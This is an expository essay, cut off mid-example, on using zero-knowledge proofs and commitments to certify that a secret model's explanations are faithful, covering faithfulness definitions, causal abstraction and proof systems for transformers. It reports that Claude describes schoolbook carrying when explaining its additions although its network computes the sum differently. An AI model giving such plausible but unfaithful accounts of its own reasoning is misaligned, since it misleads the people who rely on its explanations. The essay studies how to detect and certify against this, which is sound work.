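# Zero-Knowledge Certificates That an AI System's Explanation Is Faithful to Its Computation

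## Explanations, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The idea dates from the 1980s. Since about 2017, researchers have applied it to machine learning, where the company running a model usually wants to keep its weights secret (the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does). The company can now prove that a particular model, which it fixed in advance, gave a particular answer. It is harder to prove that the accompanying explanation is correct, partly because it is unclear exactly what one would have to prove.

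A bank that uses a secret neural network to decide on loans might refuse an applicant and tell her that her debts are too high. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) starts from a case like this, in which the two sides have different interests. The bank benefits from giving a reason that the applicant cannot contest, while the true reason might help her prove discrimination in court. Secrecy also makes it easy for the bank to cheat. It can compute the decision with one model and the reason with another, swap models for certain applicants, or replace the model after an audit. The applicant sees only the refusal and the stated reason, so she cannot tell whether her debts affected the decision.

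### Kinds of explanation

Here, an explanation is any statement about why a model gave an output. The simplest kind is a set of feature weights, one number for each part of the input, larger in magnitude for the parts that mattered more. The bank might report −0.6 for the applicant's debts and +0.1 for her income. LIME, a popular method for producing such numbers, creates many altered versions of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, counting versions closer to the original more heavily. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. For text, the features are words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a fact-checking example in which the words that matter most to the model's verdict could be "Rodney", "California" and "USA".

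Language models can also write out reasoning, either before the answer, as a chain of thought, or after it, as a justification. For example, a model asked for the square root of 0.64 might write that the square root of 64 is 8, so the answer is 0.8.

A description of an internal mechanism is a claim about what happens inside the network between input and output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which summarizes research including *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), gives an example from the company's model Claude. Claude was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers looked at the activations, the intermediate values that a network computes on the way to its output, and found a pattern representing "Dallas is in Texas" that fed into another representing "the capital of Texas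 is Austin". When they replaced the Texas pattern with a California one, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is fairly strong evidence that the model used the intermediate step.

### Faithful or merely plausible

Any of these explanations can convince its reader and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its output.

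Claude's account of how it adds numbers shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Anthropic found that when Claude adds 36 and 59, one path inside the network estimates the sum while another determines the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. If a user asks how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is plausible but is not what the network did. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), training makes such explanations likely, because a model that has learned from trillions of words and word fragments of human text tends to produce the explanation a human would write, which is plausible by default but not necessarily faithful.

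An unfaithful explanation hardly matters when a model is doing sums, but Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason, and assumes the reason is the model's own. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

People also cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because if they understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation's usefulness show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users quickly learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Researchers can instead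 test faithfulness by changing something and observing the output, as in the Texas experiment. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) traces this approach in language processing to ERASER, a benchmark in which models had to make their predictions from the extracted passages alone. But the loan applicant cannot run such experiments, because the bank keeps its network private.

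An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will differ from the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want degrees of faithfulness, judged for particular models, tasks or inputs, and regard strict faithfulness as a "unicorn". But a cryptographic proof either passes or fails, so someone has to choose a measure of faithfulness and a threshold before an explanation can be certified.

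### Committing to a secret

In cryptographic terms, the bank is the prover and the applicant is the verifier. The verifier first needs some assurance that there is one model and that it stays the same. To provide this, the bank publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the weights before any application arrives. A commitment is hiding, meaning nobody can learn the weights from the string, and binding, meaning the bank cannot later produce other weights that fit the same string.

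Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, describes a well-known scheme due to Pedersen. It uses a group, here a set of numbers with a multiplication that wraps around, and two public elements of it, g and h. To commit to a number m, the prover picks a random number z and publishes

c = g^m × h^z.

To open the commitment, the prover reveals m and z, and anyone can recompute c.

A small example shows where hiding and binding come from. Take multiplication modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23, with g = 2 and h = 3. The powers of 2 then form a group of eleven numbers. Committing to m = 7 with z = 4 gives 13 × 12 = 156, which leaves a remainder of 18. But m = 3 with z = 10 also gives 18, and so does every other m from 0 to 10 with some choice of z. The hiding is therefore perfect, because 18 carries no information about m. Binding fails in this example,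 because a prover can easily find a second pair in such a small group and use it to change the secret after committing. Real systems use enormous groups, where finding a second pair would mean computing a discrete logarithm (the exponent that turns g into h), and binding depends on the assumption that this is infeasible.

### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

A commitment only fixes the secret. To prove something about it, the prover needs a relation, written R(x, w), where x is the public data, w is the witness (the hidden data that only the prover needs to have), and R is the exact condition that links them. ZKProof (2022), a community effort to standardise zero-knowledge proofs, gives proof of age as an example. The public data come from a tamper-resistant identity chip, the witness is a birthdate with an authority's signature, and the verifier learns only that the holder is an adult.

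Arithmetic makes the division of roles easier to see. Work modulo 101, where the numbers from 0 to 100 form a finite field: one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by 0) without leaving the set. Let the relation be w × w = x, with x = 49. The relation and the number 49 are public. The prover's witness is w = 7, though 94 would do equally well, since 94 × 94 also leaves 49. The prover wants to show knowledge of a root without showing the root, and one way to do it goes in rounds:

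1. The prover picks a random r from 1 to 100 and sends a = r × r. With r = 20, a is 97.
2. The verifier tosses a coin.
3. On heads the prover sends r, and the verifier checks that its square is a. On tails the prover sends r × w, and the verifier checks that the square of that number is a × 49.

In the example, the reply on tails is 20 × 7 = 140, which leaves a remainder of 39 when divided by 101. The verifier computes 39 × 39 and 97 × 49, gets a remainder of 6 both times, and accepts the reply without ever receiving the number 7.

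Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier, as happens here. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false statement with only negligible probability. A prover with no root can prepare for heads, or can prepare for tails by choosing the reply first and working back to a suitable a, but cannot prepare for both, because dividing the tails reply by the heads reply would give a root. (The verifier must reject a = 0, which would otherwise pass either way.) A cheating prover therefore fails each round with probability at least one half, and its chance of passing twenty rounds is below one in a million. If the public number were 2, which has no square root modulo 101, these limits would apply even to a prover with unlimited computing power.

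The argument for the zero-knowledge property is that the verifier could have written the whole exchange alone, by choosing the coin toss and the reply first and computing a from them. Records forged this way have exactly the same distribution as real ones, so the verifier learns nothing about w from a real one. The general definition requires such a forger, called a simulator, for every efficient verifier, including one that departs from the protocol to extract secrets.

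Zero knowledge limits only what the proof itself reveals. It does not protect a secret that anyone can work out from the public data. In the example modulo 101, anyone can find the secret 7 by trying different values. The same limit applies to the bank's model, since Yadav and colleagues promise that their proofs leak nothing about the model beyond what its predictions and explanations already leak.

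Proving that a witness exists is weaker than proving that the prover knows one. In the example of 49, it is already obvious that a root exists. The difference matters more with a Pedersen commitment, because the committed string is consistent with every possible secret. Weights that open the commitment and lead to a loan refusal could therefore exist whatever the bank's network does. The applicant needs a proof of knowledge, which shows that the bank has weights that open the commitment and satisfy the rest of the relation.

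In machine learning, the simplest relation covers only the output. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives it as f(input) − output = 0, where f is the network, the input and output are public, and the weights are the witness. Unless the relation also ties the weights to a commitment, a bank could invent new weights to suit each answer. The size of networks makes this relation difficult to prove.

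Because the witness can be huge, it matters a great deal in practice that a proof is also succinct, meaning that it stays short and quick to check even then. For a family of succinct proofs called zk-SNARKs, Nitulescu's *zk-SNARKs* gives a length that does not depend on the size of the witness. These proofs are also non-interactive. The prover sends a single message, and in many designs a hash function replaces the verifier's coin tosses. However, their soundness is weaker. Thaler calls such systems arguments, since convincing "proofs" of false statements may exist, but finding one would take an enormous amount of computation. In experiments by Yadav and colleagues on small networks with standard LIME, the prover needed at most 1.5 minutes to produce a 13-kilobyte proof, which the verifier could check in 0.12 seconds.

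### Whatever can be checked can be proved

The square-root protocol relies on the fact that multiplying a root by a random number disguises it. Early zero-knowledge proofs all depended on special number-theoretic properties like this one, and it was not obvious that the method would extend to many other kinds of statements. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, which appeared in full in 1991, showed that if secure encryption exists, every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP contains the statements that have a witness of reasonable length that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

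Their proof handles one problem and derives the rest from it. The problem is to show that the points of a given graph can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The prover, who knows such a colouring, shuffles the three colours at random, writes each point's colour on a slip, and locks each slip in its own box. The verifier picks a line at random and receives the keys to the boxes at its two ends. If the colours differ, the prover passes the round and reshuffles the colours for the next. The verifier sees only two different random colours in each round. If no valid colouring exists, at least one line must have matching ends, so in a graph with m lines each round exposes a cheating prover with probability at least 1/m. After m² rounds, the chance that the prover escapes detection is about e^(−m), which for twenty lines and 400 rounds is roughly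 two in a billion. In the digital version, encryption replaces the boxes.

Three-colouring is NP-complete, so a mechanical translation turns any NP statement into a question about three-colouring some graph. The same translation turns a witness for the statement into a colouring, so an efficient prover who holds a witness can run the protocol. Later work extended the result beyond NP to everything that has an interactive proof.

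For an explanation, let the public data be the input, the output, the explanation and the commitment to the model, and let the witness be the weights and activations. If faithfulness can be expressed as a condition on the public data and the witness that a program can check in polynomial time, then the bank can use known cryptographic principles to prove that the condition holds without revealing the network.

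The theorem works for any relation R, so someone still has to choose one that captures faithfulness. A bank could use the theorem to prove only that its explanation is under 200 characters long. Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in the literature they surveyed, so the value of a proof depends mostly on the choice of R. The other open question is how much computation the proof requires. Polynomial time can still be impractical. For a graph with a million lines, the colouring protocol would take a trillion rounds, and a network's computation would translate into a much larger graph. Modern systems skip the colouring and work on the arithmetic directly, which reduces the time to minutes for small models.

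### Certificates that hide nothing

An older way to certify an argument is to write out every step and let somebody check them all. A typed certificate does this for written reasoning by recording the rule each step follows and the types of the rule's input and output. In the loan case, one step might take the application form and return two amounts of money, the next might take two amounts and return a ratio, and the last might take a ratio and a limit and return a decision. A program can check the chain and will reject it if, say, a date appears where the rule requires an amount. The theory behind this is the Curry-Howard correspondence, which treats proofs as programs and statements as their types.

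Such a certificate needs no commitment and no assumption that certain problems are hard to solve, but the checker reads all of it, so it keeps nothing secret. One can combine the two approaches. ZKProof lists proving that a theorem is valid as one use of zero-knowledge proofs, with the axioms and rules of inference public and the steps hidden. Whether or not the steps are hidden, the checker is testing the written argument. Claude's account of carrying the 1 would pass because every step is correct arithmetic, even though the network added the numbers in another way.

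## Turning "faithful" into a statement that can be proved

To certify an explanation, the bank has to define "faithful" as a relation that a program can check. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and an explanation of a network can be faithful under one and unfaithful under another. The difficulty of a proof depends largely on whether the definition covers one input, a sample from some distribution, or every possible input. Below, f is the committed network, x is one input (a loan application), and x_j is a single feature of x, such as the applicant's debts.

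### Definitions that mention only inputs and outputs

LIME and similar methods explain a network with a simple substitute model g that people can read. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, write the matching measure of fidelity as an average over a finite set N(x) of inputs close to x:

(1/|N(x)|) × Σ distance(f(x′), g(x′)), summed over every x′ in N(x).

The explanation counts as faithful if this average is below some threshold ε. The statement covers one application and its chosen neighbours. With 1,000 neighbours, the prover has to prove 1,000 forward passes of the committed network, evaluate g on the same inputs, and show that the average distance is below ε. The bank should not choose the neighbours, because it could pick ones where g does well. An average can also hide a large error on a few neighbours, so a stricter relation would limit the largest distance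 instead.

Sufficiency is a stronger demand. A set S of features is sufficient for the output at x if

for all x′ with x′_S = x_S, f(x′) = f(x).

In words, if the named features are fixed, the output stays the same whatever the other features are. This concerns a single decision, but it covers every application that shares the named features. If thirty yes-or-no features remain free, checking every combination takes over a billion forward passes. A weaker version requires only that the output stays the same with probability at least 1 − δ when the free features come from a stated distribution, and the prover can support that with random samples. The result then depends heavily on the distribution. If most people in the sample have low incomes, high debts will look sufficient for a refusal because the bank would refuse nearly everyone in the sample regardless of their debts.

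Counterfactual dependence is much easier to prove. The output at x depends on feature j if

there is an x′ that differs from x only in feature j, with f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The prover needs one such x′ and two forward passes, and can keep x′ secret. But the definition is easy to abuse. Suppose a bank's network subtracts debts from income, both in thousands, takes off another 10 for applicants from certain districts, and approves scores of at least 10. An applicant from one of these districts with an income of 45 and debts of 30 scores 5. With debts of 25 she would have scored 10, so the bank can truthfully prove that the refusal depended on her debts. It also depended on her district, since she would have scored 15 elsewhere, but the bank has no reason to prove that.

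To show that the district made no difference, the bank would need to prove that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that differs from x only in the district. A single altered application with a different output is a quickly checked witness for dependence, which is what the theorem about NP requires. Nobody knows of a similarly short witness for independence that works for all networks, so the prover must try every value or exploit the network's structure. With ten districts and one applicant, trying every value takes only ten forward passes. But the claim that the district never matters for any applicant covers all possible inputs, which are usually too many to check by brute force.

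### Two networks with the same behaviour

All these definitions share a weakness that shows up in networks small enough to check by hand. Let the inputs x1 and x2 be 0 or 1. Network A outputs y = x1. Network B computes two internal units, h1 = x1 × x2 and h2 = x1 × (1 − x2), and outputs y = h1 + h2.

| x1 | x2 | A: y | B: h1 | B: h2 | B: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
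| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The explanation "x2 was not used" passes three tests on both networks. Changing x2 never changes the output, x1 alone determines the output, and the substitute model g(x) = x1 agrees with both networks. These tests cover all four possible inputs, so testing more inputs cannot help.

Yet both internal units of B depend on x2. At the input (1, 1), h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. Setting h1 to 0, its value at (1, 0), changes the output from 1 to 0. Geiger and colleagues define an indirect effect as the change in output when one internal part takes the value it would have under another input, while the actual input stays the same. By this definition, changing x2 from 1 to 0 has an effect of −1 through h1 and +1 through h2, and the total effect is zero only because these cancel.

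The explanation is therefore true of B's behaviour but false of its individual units. Behavioural and internal faithfulness are different relations, and one defined only over inputs and outputs cannot distinguish A from B. Geiger and colleagues point out that LIME's developers present this as an advantage, since the method works on any model and gives the same explanation for models that behave alike.

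Something similar happens in real language models. In the Dallas example, Claude seems to have worked out the state first, but a model could also link Dallas directly to Austin. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such questions, describes experiments in which models represented the intermediate item internally when they reasoned in two steps, but skipped it when a question allowed a shortcut. Performance fell by nearly a factor of three when the researchers removed the shortcuts.

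Which relation people need depends on what they want to know. If x2 is the applicant's district and she only wants to know whether it affected her decision, the behavioural statement is enough, and it is true of B. It is not enough for an auditor who wants to know how the network will behave after an update, because B would treat the two districts differently if further training damaged h2, whereas A has no such unit.

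### Agreement under intervention

Causal abstraction is the main attempt to define internal faithfulness. It treats both the network and the explanation as causal models, meaning sets of variables computed from one another, and requires them to agree when someone intervenes on corresponding parts. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that this agreement does not by itself determine where in the network each variable of the explanation sits. That requires an alignment, which gives each variable of the explanation its own group of network variables and a function that converts the group's values into a value of that variable. Network variables that correspond to nothing in the explanation go into a leftover group.

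Let τ translate a state of the network into a state of the explanation, and let ω translate interventions in the same way. The explanation is an exact abstraction if, for every intervention I in a stated set,

τ(state of the network after I) = state of the explanation after ω(I).

In practice researchers mostly use interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input and a source input, copy one part's value from the source run into the base run, and let the base run finish. They do the same in the explanation and compare the outputs. The share of cases in which the outputs match is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

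Suppose the explanation of network B is that an intermediate variable v copies x1 and the output copies v. If v corresponds to h1 alone, the explanation and the network agree on only ten of the sixteen pairs of base and source. For example, with base (1, 0) and source (0, 0), the explanation predicts 0, but the network still outputs 1 because h2 keeps its base value. If v instead corresponds to h1 and h2 together, with v = h1 + h2, they agree on all sixteen pairs.

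Whether B uses x2 depends on what we count as a part of the network. The output depends only on the sum h1 + h2, which always equals x1. The value of x2 is preserved only in the difference h1 − h2, which doesn't affect the output. If we treat single units as the parts, B uses x2 and cancels it out, but if we treat the sum as a part, B ignores x2. Both descriptions are correct, so even an internal definition of faithfulness is not enough to determine whether an explanation of B is faithful until someone specifies the alignment.

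Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a method from an AI safety organisation, tests an explanation by randomising everything that should not matter if the explanation is right. The hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph that interprets it, and a correspondence between the two. The algorithm works backwards from the output. Where the hypothesis says that an activation represents some feature of the input, the algorithm swaps in the activation from a random input with the same value of that feature. Where the hypothesis says that an activation is irrelevant, any random input will do. The test then compares two averages over a dataset:

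|E[behaviour] − E_scrubbed[behaviour]| ≤ ε.

For network B the result again depends on how the hypothesis divides the network. If it treats h1 and h2 as separate parts and x2 as irrelevant to both, the algorithm draws x2 independently for each. When the four inputs are equally likely and x1 is 1, the output then stays at 1 only half the time and otherwise becomes 0 or 2. If the hypothesis treats h1 and h2 as one part, both receive the same random x2 and the output never changes. Redwood Research acknowledges that the test cannot eliminate every incorrect hypothesis.

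To turn either method into a certificate, the prover has to prove that it computed altered forward passes correctly. In each one, it runs the committed network on the source, runs it on the base, overwrites the chosen activations, and continues to the output. This is ordinary arithmetic on the hidden weights, so it poses no new problem in principle, but the relation must include the alignment as well as the explanation. Even when the explanation has a single intermediate variable, n inputs give n² pairs of base and source, so for realistic inputs the prover can test only a sample. The random choices must then come from outside the bank, for the same reason as with LIME's neighbours.

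Exact agreement is also too strict a requirement for most explanations. Geiger and colleagues define a graded version with three adjustable parts: a measure of similarity between states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average. They recommend no single setting, but suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation for some kinds of input and not others. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a simpler threshold, under which an abstraction of a circuit (a part of the network that performs some task) is η-faithful if its output differs from the circuit's by less than η. The paper notes that every circuit is then an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. A sensible relation must therefore also limit the explanation's size, or the bank could satisfy it with an unreadable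 copy of its own network.

### Impossibility and non-uniqueness

A prover can satisfy some popular definitions of faithfulness while the user learns almost nothing. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies feature weights that are complete and linear. Completeness means the weights add up to f(x) minus the network's average output over some baseline set of inputs. Linearity means that if the network adds up separate functions of each feature, each weight depends only on that feature's own function. Two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties. SHAP uses Shapley values from game theory, and Integrated Gradients adds up the network's slopes on the way from a baseline input to x.

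The theorem concerns a user who sees only the weights and wants to know how the output would change if one feature changed a little. For reasonably flexible models, including neural networks, no rule for reading the weights is guaranteed to beat random guessing. More precisely, let sensitivity and specificity be the rule's worst-case success rates on models with and without the behaviour in question. Then

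specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

and a user who ignores the weights and tosses a coin already achieves equality.

A single feature is enough to show why. Completeness then forces the weight to be f(x) minus the average output. Take x = 0 and a baseline spread evenly between −1 and 1. The models f(x) = x, f(x) = −x and f(x) = 0 all get a weight of 0, though the output rises with x in the first, falls in the second and stays flat in the third. The general proof shows that one can choose the weight and the model's behaviour near x independently, then adjust the model far from x to get both.

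The theorem covers the worst case, so the methods might still do better on ordinary trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of several standard datasets and comparing the weights each method gave the features with direct measurements. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both on whether raising a feature would raise the output and on whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. LIME and two methods based on local slopes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

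They advise stating the question concretely and then querying the model directly, which is good advice for certificates too. A bank can prove that it computed an applicant's SHAP weights correctly and still leave her with a false belief about whether a higher income would help. It can answer that question by proving the network's output at her actual income and at a higher one.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. The program Lean has checked the proof. Suppose income and savings rise together, and two equally good models exist, one relying more on income and the other more on savings. A ranking that puts one feature above the other and stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of the models. A commitment avoids part of this problem, because the certificate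 then concerns only one model. But if the bank retrains its model, a faithful ranking could flip even though the model is no better or worse.

Descriptions of internal mechanisms have a uniqueness problem of their own. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search its parts exhaustively. They measured a circuit's error by the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the full network,

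1 − (1/|X|) × Σ [circuit(x) = f(x)], summed over the inputs x in X,

where the bracket is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. They found 85 different circuits with zero error. These had on average 535.8 interpretations each as combinations of logic gates. Starting from candidate algorithms instead, they tried only two and found 159 ways to locate them in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

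As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of valid circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, but did not bring it down to one. These are toy networks, and nobody can run the same exhaustive search on a language model. But the last layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the problem does not seem to disappear as networks get larger.

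Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that explanations need not be unique, because several could be equally useful for predicting or controlling a network. That is a fair position for a scientist with no stake in the answer, but the bank can search through thousands of explanations that pass the test and publish the one it prefers.

The situation is even worse if the alignment can be arbitrarily complicated. Modern versions of causal abstraction first apply a reversible map to the activations, because a concept may be spread over many units. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no restriction on this map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof makes some technical assumptions, chiefly that different inputs always produce different activations and that every output is reachable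 from every layer. Roughly, the activations then contain enough information to identify the input, so a complicated enough map can make each intervention produce the output the algorithm predicts.

They also trained such maps on Pythia, a family of open language models. The task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm tracked the order of the names. With a flexible map, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even on models with random weights, which could not do the task. A certificate that allowed any map would therefore be nearly worthless, even if its cryptography were perfect.

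### Restricting the mapping and fixing the test

One response is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly tracked the model's ability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. But there is growing evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways, and a linear test would reject correct explanations of those concepts.

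Linear maps can also let false explanations through. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for the "carry the 1" variable in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, as it added two-digit numbers. They trained a linear map, only slightly more flexible than a rotation, and used it to switch the carry on and off. In a successful intervention, the model adds 27 and 64 but takes the carry from 18 + 11, which has none, so it answers 81 instead of 91. Interventions using the map gave strong results.

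It had done so by joining two unrelated directions in activation space. One separated additions that need a carry from those that do not, and the other shifted the answer by ten. Removing both directions lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model did not need the supposed carry variable, though it is not conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Sutter and colleagues conclude that agreement under intervention is necessary for a faithful feature but not sufficient, even with linear maps or rotations. A relation for certificates should therefore add at least a removal test, which requires the model to do worse at the task without the feature.

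Another reply is to fix the test before anyone sees the results. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns the loose idea that small circuits explain a model's abilities into formal hypotheses with statistical tests. The tests exposed weaknesses in published circuits. Removing 20% of the connections from two of them barely changed how well they approximated the model. A bank could similarly commit to the weights, then publish the explanation, the alignment and the threshold, and only then receive random test inputs.

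This stops the bank from fitting the alignment to the test inputs, but fresh inputs of the same kind are not enough. The maps that succeeded on random Pythia models passed on sentences outside their training data but failed on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. A good test therefore has to include inputs that differ systematically from those used to find the alignment, and someone other than the bank should choose them. Even then, the bank could privately compare many explanations and publish a convenient one that generalises well. I expect rules on which variables an explanation must mention, such as the applicant's district, to help more with that than a higher threshold.

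### From a sentence to a formula

So far the explanation has been a formula, a set of features or a small algorithm, but the applicant gets a sentence such as "your debts were too high". Before the bank can prove anything about this sentence, somebody has to translate it into a precise statement. It could mean that lower debts would have led to approval, that debts at this level lead to refusal whatever the other features are, or that an internal variable representing debt passed the decisive information to the output. For the applicant with an income of 45 and debts of 30, the first reading is true but the second is false, because with an income of 60 she would have scored 20 and got the loan.

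Experts face the same problem with technical claims. Redwood Research discusses what it means to say that part of a network "doesn't matter". One can test this by setting the part's activations to zero, to their average, or to the values they take on a random other input. Redwood prefers the random replacement, because the claim is usually meant to say that the part carries no information relevant to the task, and zeros or averages may disturb the network for other reasons. For network B, "x2 was not used" is just as ambiguous, since it is true if it means that x2 never affects the output but false if it means that no unit depends on x2.

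A proof cannot settle which translation is right, because the relation R contains only the formal statement. The verifier learns that an inequality holds for, say, column 7 of the input. The proof does not show that column 7 contains the applicant's debts, which is a fact about the bank's records, or that the inequality matches what she understands by "too high", which is a fact about English. The bank could have a language model do the translation and prove that it ran the model correctly, but the applicant would still have to trust the model's translation.

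Proving that a trained classifier judged an explanation faithful doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful, because the classifier can be wrong. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) use an ordinary-language definition: written reasoning should reflect how the model computes the relevant information. They trained a classifier on reasoning labelled faithful or unfaithful, and it reached an average balanced accuracy of about 75% on one of the models they tested. A bank could prove that such a classifier accepted its explanation, but the classifier would still be wrong about a quarter of the time.

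A regulator could at least make the translation public by publishing a list of permitted sentences, each with a formula, and requiring banks to prove the formula for every sentence they send. For "your debts were too high", the formula might specify a lower amount of debt at which the network would have approved the loan. A separate mandatory formula might cover the applicant's district. Lawyers and consumer groups could argue over the list without seeing any bank's weights.

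## How a model's forward pass is proved without revealing the weights

Most of the definitions above require the bank to prove that its committed network gives a particular output on a particular input. Cryptographers call this a proof of inference. A certificate for one explanation may need thousands of these proofs, so the computation they require largely determines which explanations anyone can certify.

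Recent research mostly concerns language models, which are far larger than any loan model. Nearly all of them are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), represents each token as a row of numbers, and passes these rows through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is matrix multiplication, and many of the matrices contain weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for transformers in unusual detail. Its main test model is Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights in 64 layers.

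### Committing to billions of weights

The Pedersen commitment described earlier fixes a single number. For billions of weights, Sable and several other recent systems first encode the whole list so that changing even one weight changes most of the encoded values. They use a Reed-Solomon code, which treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at more points than there are weights, for example twice as many. The weights 3 and 5 become 3 + 5t, whose values at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 8, 13 and 18. If the bank later changes the 5 to a 6, the values become 3, 9, 15 and 21, so three of the four change. Two different polynomials with n coefficients agree at fewer than n points, so with twice as many points as weights, any two different lists of weights differ in more than half of their encoded values. A modest number of random spot checks will therefore almost certainly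 expose a switch.

The prover hashes the encoded values, then hashes the results together in pairs, repeating until one short string remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the final string is the commitment. To reveal one encoded value later, the prover sends it with the neighbouring hashes on its path to the final string, and the verifier recomputes that string.

Each revealed value leaks a little information about the weights. Every Sable proof reveals about 600 unmasked encoded values from each column of weights, so a client who collected about 19,000 proofs could work out all the weights. Solberg therefore recommends the current system only for models whose weights are already public. A system that keeps weights secret can add random numbers to each column before encoding it, which makes the revealed values look random. But a fixed supply of random numbers can mask only a fixed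 number of revealed values, so this kind of commitment can hide the weights for only a limited number of proofs.

### Turning the network into exact arithmetic

A proof needs a function with exactly one correct answer for each input, but language models normally run on floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. This means the order of additions can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. The order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers can depend on how many requests it is handling, so the same model can give slightly different results for the same prompt.

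Developers therefore quantise the model, replacing its floating-point numbers with integers. Sable represents each weight as an integer from −127 to 127, multiplied by a power of two shared across a group of weights. With a scale of 1/128, the weight 0.37 becomes 47, which represents about 0.367. This rounding loses some accuracy. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard test text.

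Rounding also has to become an equation. To divide 1,000 by 64 and round to the nearest integer, the prover supplies the result 16 and a remainder of 8, and the proof checks that

1,000 + 32 = 64 × 16 + 8

and that the remainder lies between 0 and 63. The extra 32, half of 64, makes the division round to the nearest integer instead of always down.

The proof uses arithmetic in a finite field, like the numbers modulo 101 used earlier. Modulo 101, a true sum of 150 is the same as 49, so a bank could cheat by claiming an activation of 49 and still satisfy the equation. Solberg uses a field of about two billion numbers, which makes arithmetic fast because each number fits in one machine word, but it then has to prove limits on the values at every step. The sums in a linear layer can have up to about 33,000 terms, and they stay below 2^29, roughly a quarter of the field's size. Two earlier systems,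 zkLLM and zkGPT, avoid the problem by using fields so large that no intermediate value can wrap around, but multiplication in those fields is slower.

After quantisation, a layer is a long list of equations, and the prover's witness consists of the weights and every intermediate value. A language model writes its reply one token at a time, but the reply is finished before the proof starts. The prover can run the model once over the prompt and reply together, then prove that single forward pass and the choice of each token. Even so, Sable has to commit to about 83 billion intermediate values for 4,096 tokens. No client could check each one, so the verifier relies on random tests.

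### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published a way to check a matrix product without recomputing it. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the prover claims that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier works modulo 101, picks a random vector, say r = (2, 9), and computes:

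- B × r = (5 × 2 + 6 × 9, 7 × 2 + 8 × 9) = (64, 86).
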